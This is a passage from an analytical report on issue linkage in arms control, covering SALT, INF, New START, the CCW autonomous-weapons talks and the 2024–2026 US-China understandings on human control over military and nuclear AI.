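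Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the agenda as something the negotiators choose, whereas most accounts of diplomacy take it as given. Bargaining can succeed only if there is a "zone of possible agreement", a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create or widen this zone, as in the table, but it can also shrink or destroy it. Removing an issue, or adding or removing a party, can have the same effects. Sebenius also warned that larger packages take more information to judge and may have connections that nobody foresaw.

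Rivalry makes such packages harder to agree on. A may object that B gains three times as much as it does. If A subtracts *k* times B's gain from its own, as in the earlier model of relative gains, the package is worth 1 − 3*k* to A, which is negative once *k* exceeds one third. The two governments could adjust the terms, but they would first have to agree on how many chip licences a given amount of military restraint is worth. A would also be granting export licences, which are visible, in return for restraint that it could hardly check.

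Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, found that changes in knowledge and goals lead governments to see issues as connected. Haas drew on a distinction between tactical links, which exist only because somebody wants leverage, and substantive links, which reflect a real connection between the issues. For example, the time a leader has to respond to a missile attack affects how much the leader will rely on software, so the two issues are substantively linked whether or not diplomats want them to be.

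Haas thought that negotiators in the UN talks on the law of the sea had packaged issues together too early, since the issues had little in common except being on or under the water. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this judgment and calls it "really wrong". The outcome partly supports both views. In 1982 states adopted a single treaty covering coastal waters, straits, fishing and seabed mining, but the United States voted against it because of the mining rules and still has not joined.

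### Holding an agreement hostage

Now suppose the AI rule is worth 2 to each state and would pass easily, but B says it will sign only if A also meets a demand from a different dispute.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AI rule | +2 | +2 |
| B's demand | −5 | +4 |
| Both together | −3 | +6 |

A refuses the demand, and the AI rule fails even though neither state objected to it. Meeting the demand would hurt A more than it would help B, so no compensation could make both states better off than with the AI rule alone.

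B may still have acted sensibly. It could have had 2 for certain. If it holds out, it gets 6 if A yields and nothing if A refuses, so if A yields with probability *p*, B gets 6*p* on average. That is more than 2 whenever *p* is above one third.

With these scores A will never yield, since losing 3 is worse than getting nothing. But B can't see A's scores. A would yield if it valued the AI rule at more than 5, so *p* is B's guess at how likely A is to value it that highly. A government that keeps describing a rule as urgent raises this guess and makes it more tempting for others to hold out.

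The one-third figure also assumes that B loses the AI rule for good if A refuses. Most diplomatic forums meet again the next year. Let *q* be the chance that B can still get the original agreement afterwards. Holding out then pays if

6*p* + 2*q*(1 − *p*) > 2,

which means that *p* must exceed (1 − *q*)/(3 − *q*). If *q* is 0.5, B needs to see only a 20% chance that A will yield, and if *q* is 0.8, about 9% is enough. In a permanent forum, trying one's luck is cheap.

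Outsiders cannot easily tell whether B wanted the AI rule at all. A state that dislikes a rule can reject it openly and take the blame, or it can attach a demand that it expects others to refuse and then blame them. The best evidence is what the state does once the demand is no longer at issue, because a government that wanted the agreement should then accept it. Its earlier statements about the agreement and any cooperation it quietly continued during the dispute also help show what it wanted.

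### Making one agreement enforce another

Linkage can also help states keep an agreement, since a state that cheats on one issue risks losing the benefits of both. In the basic repeated game from earlier, a state scores 3 for mutual restraint on AI, 4 for successful cheating and 2 for an arms race. Restraint holds if *w*, the weight a state gives to the next round, is at least 0.5.

The states might also have a trade agreement in which cooperation again scores 3 and cheating 4, but a breakdown scores only 1. Its threshold is lower, at (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or about 0.33, because the states lose more if the agreement breaks down. If they agree that breaking either agreement ends both, a state that cheats does best by breaking both at once. The threshold for the pair is then (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

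| Weight on the next round (*w*) | Separate agreements | Linked agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Both hold | Both hold |
| 0.45 | Only trade holds | Both hold |
| 0.37 | Only trade holds | Both fail |
| 0.30 | Both fail | Both fail |

At 0.45, linkage allows the AI agreement to hold. The trade agreement has more deterrent than it needs, and the surplus helps deter violations of the weaker AI agreement, which *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes as reallocating "slack enforcement power". At 0.37, the AI agreement fails even with linkage, and the trade agreement, which would have survived by itself, fails with it. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* examines a similar trade-off among larger groups, where linkage may bring more states into one agreement while driving some out of the other. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in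 in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) also finds that a formal tie can make cooperation more viable in some cases but not in others.

All this assumes that states would notice a violation, which is doubtful for military AI.

### Kissinger and SALT II

In February 1969, about two weeks after taking office, President Richard Nixon told his senior officials that he would not separate arms control from other disputes with the Soviet Union. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, knew that Moscow wanted talks on nuclear weapons, and they hoped to get Soviet help with Vietnam and the Middle East in return. The talks opened that November anyway, though there was little sign of that help.

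By 1972 the Soviet Union was keeping arms control separate from the Vietnam War. In May the United States mined the harbour of Haiphong, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies for North Vietnam. Two weeks later Soviet leaders welcomed Nixon to Moscow and signed the first strategic arms agreements, because they wanted the agreements more than they wanted to protest over Vietnam.

A narrower link did contribute to those agreements. As van der Horst and Niu recount in *Navigating Multipolarity*, the United States wanted to limit Soviet land- and submarine-based missiles, while the Soviet Union feared that American missile defences would weaken its deterrent. The two governments combined limits on both in one package. This resembles the first example above, but here the issues were directly related, because a country needs more missiles if its rival can shoot some of them down.

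Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the next treaty, SALT II, in June 1979. It capped each side's long-range missile launchers and bombers at 2,400, and later at 2,250. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one.

The treaty was already in trouble when the invasion ended its chances of ratification, which required 67 Senate votes. Opponents said that it left the Soviet Union with too many heavy missiles, and that the United States could no longer monitor compliance properly because it had lost two listening posts in the Iranian revolution. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden, the region of Ethiopia where Moscow and Cuba had intervened two years before the invasion of Afghanistan.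 Carter plainly wanted the treaty, so he was not using the invasion as a pretext, though some senators probably were.

Yet the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to SALT II's limits until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them. For six years, the two governments could keep missile limits separate from their dispute over Afghanistan, as long as the Senate did not have to vote on the treaty.

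### The missiles that Gorbachev untied

Linkage did its most identifiable damage in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, and removing it also helped most there. The superpowers had been negotiating since 1981 over these missiles, which could strike across Europe but not across the Atlantic. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to remove them all from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere.

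But Gorbachev insisted on a single package that also included deep cuts in long-range weapons and a ten-year ban on work outside the laboratory on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile defence. Reagan rejected the ban, and the leaders went home without signing anything. Van der Horst and Niu still regard the summit as a turning point because it showed how much the two sides might agree on.

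On 28 February 1987, Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, although Reagan had conceded nothing on SDI. In December they signed the INF Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

After Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition of a missile treaty, one followed in under ten months, so it is reasonable to blame linkage for the failure at Reykjavik. The treaty also depended on the Soviet Union agreeing to scrap more than twice as many missiles as the United States and to admit inspectors, but those concessions could not have produced a treaty while the SDI condition remained.

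The hostage example helps to explain why Gorbachev changed course. Reagan had shown no sign of yielding, which lowered *p*. Stopping SDI was also becoming less valuable, because Soviet scientists, including the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, argued that it would not work well enough to justify blocking other agreements. Gorbachev first gave up the link between SDI and missiles in Europe, which was weaker because SDI was meant mainly to stop long-range missiles. The Soviet Union kept cuts in long-range weapons tied to missile defence until September 1989, and the two countries signed a treaty on those cuts in 1991.

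### New START and the war in Ukraine

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, kept working after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 but fared much worse after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that Washington wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while seeking Russia's strategic defeat and helping Ukraine attack them.

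*The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (Rand 2024) reports that Russia has repeatedly refused arms control talks, arguing that it cannot separate issues integral to strategic stability. Van der Horst and Niu offer two explanations. Moscow considers the wider security order unfavourable, so it wants to negotiate over nuclear weapons together with Ukraine and NATO's expansion. It also relies more on its nuclear forces now that the war has weakened its conventional ones. This reliance would make Russia less interested in nuclear limits even if the United States made concessions on Ukraine.

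Putin's complaint about inspections had some merit, because a country whose bomber bases are under attack has a fair reason to keep out inspectors from its opponent's main supplier. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in Iraq. The case for linking the warhead limits to the war was much weaker. Russia said it would keep observing the limits despite the suspension, and in September 2025, while the war continued, Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. He would hardly have made that offer if Russia could not separate nuclear limits from the war. Linkage therefore explains the loss of inspections and talks better than it explains the loss of the limits.

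New START expired in February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021, so they needed a new agreement. Donald Trump had long wanted China to join any such deal, which in Sebenius's terms means adding a party. China does not want to join and says that the United States and Russia should first reduce their own arsenals. Van der Horst and Niu cite estimates of about 500 Chinese warheads, compared with 3,708 American and 4,380 Russian ones. American experts reply that China's arsenal is growing fast enough to matter already.

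China also tends to tie a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons to American missile defence and to weapons in space. After New START expired, the Trump administration promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control. But Kimball (2026) wrote in September, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that the administration had since failed to engage constructively with either China or Russia on nuclear weapons.

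### China's suspension over Taiwan

American and Chinese officials held a rare meeting on arms control in Washington in November 2023. The Americans proposed a hotline between the two countries' strategic commands, notice of missile launches, and measures to avoid incidents in space. According to van der Horst and Niu, the Chinese delegation did not respond, and China later declined to schedule another meeting. In July 2024 Beijing announced that it was suspending the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

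The order of events makes it doubtful that the arms sales were the main cause. China had already stopped arranging meetings, and the United States had been selling arms to Taiwan for decades, including the year China agreed to talk. China had a separate reason for reluctance. Its arsenal is much smaller than America's, and its officials worry that openness would make the arsenal easier to destroy.

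China's linkage of nuclear talks to Taiwan is partly substantive, although it is also convenient. Van der Horst and Niu describe a consistent Chinese practice of offering nuclear talks as a "carrot" when relations are good and withdrawing them when relations are bad. American officials have wanted to keep the talks separate, because rivals need them most when relations are bad. Both positions make sense. China's does because calm in the Taiwan Strait lowers the risk of a war that could turn nuclear, and the American one does because two countries that might fight such a war have good reason to discuss how to control it.

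China applied this linkage selectively. In September 2024, two months after the suspension, it gave the United States advance notice of a long-range missile test, much as the Americans had proposed the year before. In November, Xi Jinping joined Joe Biden in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither step required China to reveal anything about its arsenal or appear to have forgiven the arms sales.

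### The quarrel over observers

The November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons nearly failed over a different issue, Russia's attempt to restrict when observers could speak at CCW meetings. Russia was targeting the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia wanted observers to speak in a single segment at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". If any member complained of a breach, the whole segment would stop.

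The week before the conference, Russia made these terms a condition for adopting the agendas of two annual CCW meetings, one on mines and booby traps and the other on explosive remnants of war. Both meetings ended without an agenda. Ireland called the terms "a prospective veto" over what observers might say, and Germany and other EU members said that letting one delegation end the segment would upend the president's powers. The United States and Panama also objected. On 16 November Russia blocked the main conference's agenda too, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

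Russia had surprisingly little to gain from silencing the EU. All 27 EU countries are CCW members and can condemn Russia in their own names, so Russia would have avoided only one speech among many.

Even so, Russia probably did not invent the grievance to stop a treaty on autonomous weapons, since it had blocked two meetings on other subjects for the same reason. The disputes also seem to have been separate, because the United States opposed a binding treaty, as Russia did, but disagreed with Russia over observers.

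The agenda dispute does not explain why the treaty mandate failed. Le Poidevin had reported American and Russian opposition ten weeks before the dispute. The conference resolved the dispute early in the week, but Russia still refused a mandate to negotiate, as Løvold reported. Unlike with the INF Treaty, settling the linked issue did not lead to consent. At most, the dispute used up some of the conference's five days.

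The consensus rule made this possible because it applies to the agenda as well as the final text, so a state with a complaint about any issue can stop all work. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, calls such a system "vulnerable to strategic exploitation". Many other forums would have settled the question of speaking slots by a vote.

### Should diplomats discuss AI in nuclear forums?

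Lindsay Rand, a nuclear policy researcher at Stanford, had warned in 2024 that AI could become entangled in older disputes in much this way. That July, diplomats met in Geneva to prepare for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear powers have promised to work towards disarmament. The delegates disagreed about much else, but almost all seemed to want to talk more about AI. Many hoped that a shared interest in reducing its risks would help revive the nuclear talks.

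Rand thought tying issues together could instead block agreement. A state might refuse to discuss AI in nuclear command unless its rivals first reduced the missiles that threatened its ability to retaliate. It could argue that those missiles leave it so little time to respond that it needs AI to decide faster. Few governments would accept that condition, so the talks would stall on both AI and missiles. Rand also feared that vague discussion of AI's revolutionary effects would encourage an arms race and distract diplomats from more urgent nuclear problems.

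As an alternative, Rand proposed a new forum for technical questions that would include AI specialists. It could begin with something narrow and fairly harmless, such as using AI to analyse satellite images for verification, and later pass its findings to the nuclear diplomats. Rand suggested modelling it on the CCW's group of experts on autonomous weapons. That group now looks like a poor model, because the war in Ukraine affected it in November 2026 even though it has a single technical subject. The same governments attend it and bring the same disputes. A narrow agenda can keep states from trading unrelated concessions in a forum, but it gives no protection if one state can block the agenda itself.

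Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that China might discuss how AI could lead to nuclear escalation even though it will not discuss the size of its arsenal. Either government could share its assessment of a particular system and let the other correct it. They could also plan how to communicate in an emergency caused by an AI error. Such conversations might grow into the wider strategic dialogue that China has avoided.

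The same article's example of space should temper this hope. Washington and Beijing once found space fairly easy to discuss because they had fewer old grievances about it. It became more strategically important as both countries invested in military satellites and the United States planned new missile defences. Military AI seems likely to become more strategically important too, and probably faster.

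Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, rejects Rand's separation altogether and argues that the dangers of AI and nuclear war can no longer be "governed in isolation". Kimball wants the nuclear-armed states to commit formally to human control over nuclear use and to discuss automated "firebreaks" to keep AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Kimball also proposes regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, an end to postures that call for prompt retaliation, and a declaration that nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack.

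These measures fit together, because a leader who does not have to retaliate within minutes has less need for fast software. As a package, though, they come close to what Rand feared. Several nuclear powers, including the United States, have long declined to say that their weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. If a promise about AI depended on such a declaration, they would probably reject both.

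The record of the NPT's review conferences supports Rand's point about packages. The conferences adopt a single final document by consensus, so a dispute over one issue can block agreement on all the others. In 2015 the conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the document over its passages on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian troops were occupying.

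At that same 2022 conference, however, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use. They made the pledge in their own working paper, which needed nobody else's approval, and it still stood after the conference failed. A nuclear forum can therefore be a good place to announce a promise about AI even when it is hard to negotiate one there.

The next review conference opened in New York in April 2026. In mid-May, before it ended, Chatham House mentioned reports of an emerging consensus there and suggested that Trump and Xi could add to it by reaffirming the 2024 promise. Agreement on the principle has spread, but when Kimball reviewed progress in September, there were still no agreed definitions or ways to hold anyone to account, and the nuclear powers had not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice.

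Neither prediction has been very accurate so far. AI has not revived nuclear diplomacy, and the nuclear powers have not demanded concessions for supporting the basic principle. The three Western governments asked for nothing in return for their pledge, and neither, at least publicly, did China. Rand's argument may prove more accurate once governments discuss measures that require them to give something up, such as limits on software that advises commanders during a crisis, but they have barely started on those.

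In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states voted in favour, fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against, and dozens abstained. A year later a much larger majority supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in an Assembly committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

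Combining AI with nuclear weapons seems to have reduced support, though the gap of over forty votes is only a rough measure because the texts differed in more than their subject. The United States had already endorsed human control in 2022 and 2024, which suggests that in 2025 it objected to the resolution's other contents or to Assembly supervision. The Trump administration may also have felt less committed to Biden's promises. No state could block the resolution over another dispute, but its supporters could not make the nuclear powers carry it out.

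## What have the United States and China agreed on military AI?

According to American officials, the United States and China have made each other two promises about military AI since 2024. The first, made in November 2024 and announced by both governments, is that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second, from November 2026, is that humans should be involved in major military actions. The public evidence for the second promise is a television interview with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Neither promise is legally binding.

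### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials should hold talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and made no commitments. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of these discussions modest.

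Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also spoke of developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". A government that let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons would clearly have broken its word. It would be harder to show that a government had failed to be "prudent and responsible", because those words describe an attitude and no government is likely to admit that its weapons programme is imprudent.

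Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025 was mainly about trade and led to a truce in their tariff war. In its account of the meeting, China listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate, along with telecoms fraud and infectious diseases. Neither government announced a commitment on military AI.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said in July it was ready to implement the leaders' "important consensus" on AI. The publicly announced consensus was only to hold talks.

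The first round took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Beforehand, the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that the two sides were unlikely to solve any major problems and would probably try to define basic terms, such as "frontier AI model."

Xi visited the White House on 24 September. According to the American fact sheet on the visit, summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China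 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements still gave no details of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The two governments had therefore committed to another meeting and a means of contact, but not to reporting any particular event. The channel might not cover weapons. Bessent spoke of warnings about serious incidents involving a country's models, which sounds more like a company losing control of an AI system than a naval drone firing on the wrong ship. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link for military accidents since 2008, but either side can decline a call. China's defence minister declined one from the American defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

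On 10 November 2026, Bessent said in a speech that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements. Reuters reported his remarks in a story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

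### Did Beijing confirm the Shenzhen understanding?

China published its own accounts of both autumn meetings. The Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) covers the Washington meeting, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) covers the one in Shenzhen.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
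|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits"; a channel for "SI incidents" | The two sides "can continue their dialogue on AI" and exchange views on "its risks and benefits"; AI "must be kept under human control" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans "always" involved in military decisions; no autonomy for "major military actions" | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |

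Both September accounts use the phrase "risks and benefits", which suggests that officials had agreed on the wording. The Shenzhen accounts have much less in common. Xi spoke about AI in general, while Bessent spoke about military decisions. Xi's "control" is also a stronger word than Bessent's "involved".

Xinhua did not present Xi's sentence as an agreement either, but listed it among the things Xi said the two countries should do. Elsewhere in the article, Xinhua reported that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so it could have used those words for military AI if Beijing had wanted it to. Xi had also called for human control of AI in nearly the same terms in September, two months before the supposed agreement. His Shenzhen remark is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

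Later that day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a short joint declaration. According to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though it would have been a natural place to repeat the Lima promise and bring Russia into it.

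Other Chinese silences are less significant. Nobody asked about military AI at the foreign ministry's briefing on 20 November, but the ministry posted the transcript hours before Reuters reported Bessent's remarks. Beijing does not seem to have denied the remarks since. Inventing an agreement would also have been risky for Bessent, because the two presidents were due to meet again in Miami within a month. The presidents most likely said something of this kind to each other, and Bessent paraphrased it.

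Neither government appears to have published a text. No report that the dialogue round due in November took place had appeared by early December, although Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it on 24 November as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly or counted the leaders' own conversation as the round.

Even if the round did take place, it may not have dealt with weapons. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people on the Chinese side who said that time had been very short in September and that concrete issues would come up in November. It suggested that the two sides define a "major risk", decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and give other countries a voice. The incidents it described were models escaping or going out of control.

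### What "involved" and "major" leave out

Without a text, the content of the understanding depends on Bessent's wording, and he gave three versions in one interview:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

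Each version of the promise is narrower than the one before. The first covers any decision, the second only major actions, and the third only the launch of a major operation. The table shows how each version applies to five situations.

| Situation | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | "Major military operation" launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer takes seconds to approve each target that software proposes | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
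| A ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles | Doubtful | Permitted | Permitted |
| A drone finds and attacks a truck an hour after its launch | Doubtful | Permitted | Permitted |
| A general orders a raid on an airbase, and a thousand drones choose the targets | Doubtful | Doubtful | Permitted |
| Software starts a war without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The doubtful cases depend on what "involved" means. It could mean that a person approves each strike, supervises the weapon, or only switches it on. Someone has to switch on even an autonomous weapon, so a government could claim that a human is involved in everything the weapon does. On that reading, all three versions forbid only the last situation.

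The word "major" creates a different gap. Suppose the software on an uncrewed Chinese boat misinterprets a manoeuvre near Taiwan and the boat fires on an American patrol vessel. One exchange of fire is hardly a major military action, but it could lead to one within hours. The understanding would then require human involvement in the retaliation, after software had caused the crisis.

Neither army would have to change any known practice to comply with the narrowest version. For example, Claude helped American forces identify a target about every 86 seconds on the first day of the war with Iran, and that use would have complied because people had ordered the campaign.

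The widest version, in which "involved" means approving each decision, would require both countries to give up weapons they already use. Both navies have guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. Trump and Xi are very unlikely to have meant that version.

Even the wording of the understanding looks like the minimum both governments could accept. Keeping humans "involved" is a weaker requirement than the human control that China says it prefers or the human judgment that the Pentagon's directive requires. In 2024, the two governments did agree on "control", but only over the use of nuclear weapons. The wording is weak evidence, though, because Bessent was speaking on television and may not have chosen each word carefully.

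The promise might still matter when the Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09, because an official who opposed more autonomy in large operations could cite what the president told Xi. But Bessent, as Treasury secretary, has no authority over the armed forces, and neither government has announced an order to its military to carry out the understanding.

As with any promise of human control, a breach would be hard to prove, because the attacker could say that a general had given the order and no outsider could disprove it.

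The promise could even make an accident harder to explain. A government whose drones had attacked by mistake would want to tell its rival quickly that no person had ordered the attack, but that would mean admitting it had broken the promise. A rival that had believed the promise would be inclined to think that someone had given the order.

### Nuclear decisions and nuclear software

The Lima statement is firmer than the Shenzhen understanding because both governments published it, but it covers only one step in the long process that can lead to a nuclear launch. Satellites and radars detect what may be a missile launch. Software separates missiles from sunlight, satellites and debris, and officers judge whether the warning is real. Planners present the leader with options. The leader decides, a communications system transmits the order, and crews carry it out. Human control over "the decision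 to use nuclear weapons" applies to the leader's choice, so China and the United States could automate the warning, the analysis and the list of options without breaking the commitment.

Those earlier steps can largely settle the choice. Suppose a warning system detects 99.9% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is

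(0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 1%.

In a crisis, a leader might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a hundred, and the same alarm from the same software would then seem 99% certain to be real. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the leader's judgment depends on existing fears and on how the software presents its findings. A leader with ten minutes to decide, one alarming figure and a short list of options is only formally in control.

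The United States promised less in its joint statement with China than it had already promised on its own. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers warning and analysis, at least where they are critical, and "executing" covers the launch. The joint statement, issued two years later, used neither word. China may have refused to say anything about its warning systems, which would fit its general reluctance to discuss its smaller arsenal.

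The Lima statement is still useful because it rules out a system that would retaliate automatically, and China had not joined the similar pledge that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. But it does not limit the use of AI to find a rival's missile submarines or attack its command networks, either of which could make a leader feel pressure to fire first.

### Chips, copied models and tariffs

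The weeks around the Shenzhen summit would have been a good time to make agreement on one issue depend on another, if governments regularly did that. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Bessent said that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to stop Chinese customers from getting such chips through other countries or renting computing power in data centres there.

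At a Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference, a journalist described a new licence requirement for exports to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the measure "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the common understandings between China and the United States, and said that China would do what was necessary to protect its interests (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, 2026).

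American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, or training a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in 2025, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies in 2026. These accusations give Washington another argument for restrictions, since a company that can copy a model needs fewer chips to catch up. Nothing public suggests that either government offered concessions on copying or chips in exchange for a promise about military AI.

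Trade was also unsettled. In September the two sides had extended their tariff truce by only two months, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Bessent called the trade discussion in Shenzhen "robust" but gave no specifics. A week later Washington announced a plan to raise tariffs on Chinese goods to 20%, and to double that if talks failed. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that tariff wars served nobody's interests (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2026*, 2026).

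China did not publicly make easier access to chips a condition of the Shenzhen understanding, and the United States did not publicly demand anything on copying or trade. This is evidence of compartmentalisation, but it would be stronger if Beijing had confirmed the understanding, because China could be withholding confirmation as leverage.

The Lima nuclear promise is better evidence. Biden and Xi made it four months after China suspended arms control talks over Taiwan. On 2 December 2024, about two weeks after Lima, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls, and the next day China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. Despite these restrictions, neither government withdrew the promise.

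The AI dialogue is more exposed to other disputes than the promises are. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first round took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". If the trade talks collapse, the AI talks may lose their forum. By contrast, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the Americans treated those talks as a specialised way of managing risk, while China saw them more as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship, somewhat like its past climate dialogues with Washington. China suspended its climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, had visited Taiwan.

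A promise that humans will stay involved can remain in place even if a trade war stops officials from meeting. But they would have to meet to define "involved" and "major", so a tariff dispute could leave those terms permanently undefined.

### Does it have "nothing to do with competition"?

Bessent told CNBC that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military understanding that a human must be involved before any major operation. "There's nothing to do with competition", he said. In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

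He has a point about this promise. Both countries can still build the same weapons, train the same models and use them at the same speed, so the promise cannot change who is ahead. A government that cares about its rival's gains as much as its own therefore has no reason to refuse it.

Competition helps explain why the promise was so small. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A rule that a person must approve every target would slow down drone swarms, and each government would want to know which side's swarms it would slow more. On the Friday of Bessent's interview, diplomats in Geneva were bargaining over the CCW's next mandate. None of the drafts Løvold recorded from that night contains the Shenzhen formula, although two of the most important governments in the room had supposedly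 just agreed on it.

The two leaders seem to have been able to keep the promise separate from their other disputes because it required little of either country. A state that gives up nothing by making a promise has little reason to demand a concession in return. Withholding the promise would also give it little leverage, because the promise is worth little to the other side. China could gain by holding out only if the United States might loosen its chip controls in return. No American president would do that for an assurance that Chinese generals, not software, would make any decision to start a war, because China has every reason to want that anyway.

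Trump and Xi may also have agreed because they wanted good relations. They had planned four meetings for 2026 and needed something to announce at each one, which may be why they stated a principle neither disputed. But this doesn't explain why they could agree on this principle and not on tariffs or chips, where an announcement would have been at least as welcome.

If the two promises stayed separate from other disputes mainly because they demanded little, more demanding promises should be harder to keep separate. A limit on swarms, or a right to see the records after an incident, would take something away from each army and be valuable enough for the other side to hold out for concessions. But two undemanding promises don't show that rivals would refuse a demanding one, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted several that required them to give up weapons.

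## What did rival powers achieve in earlier arms control?

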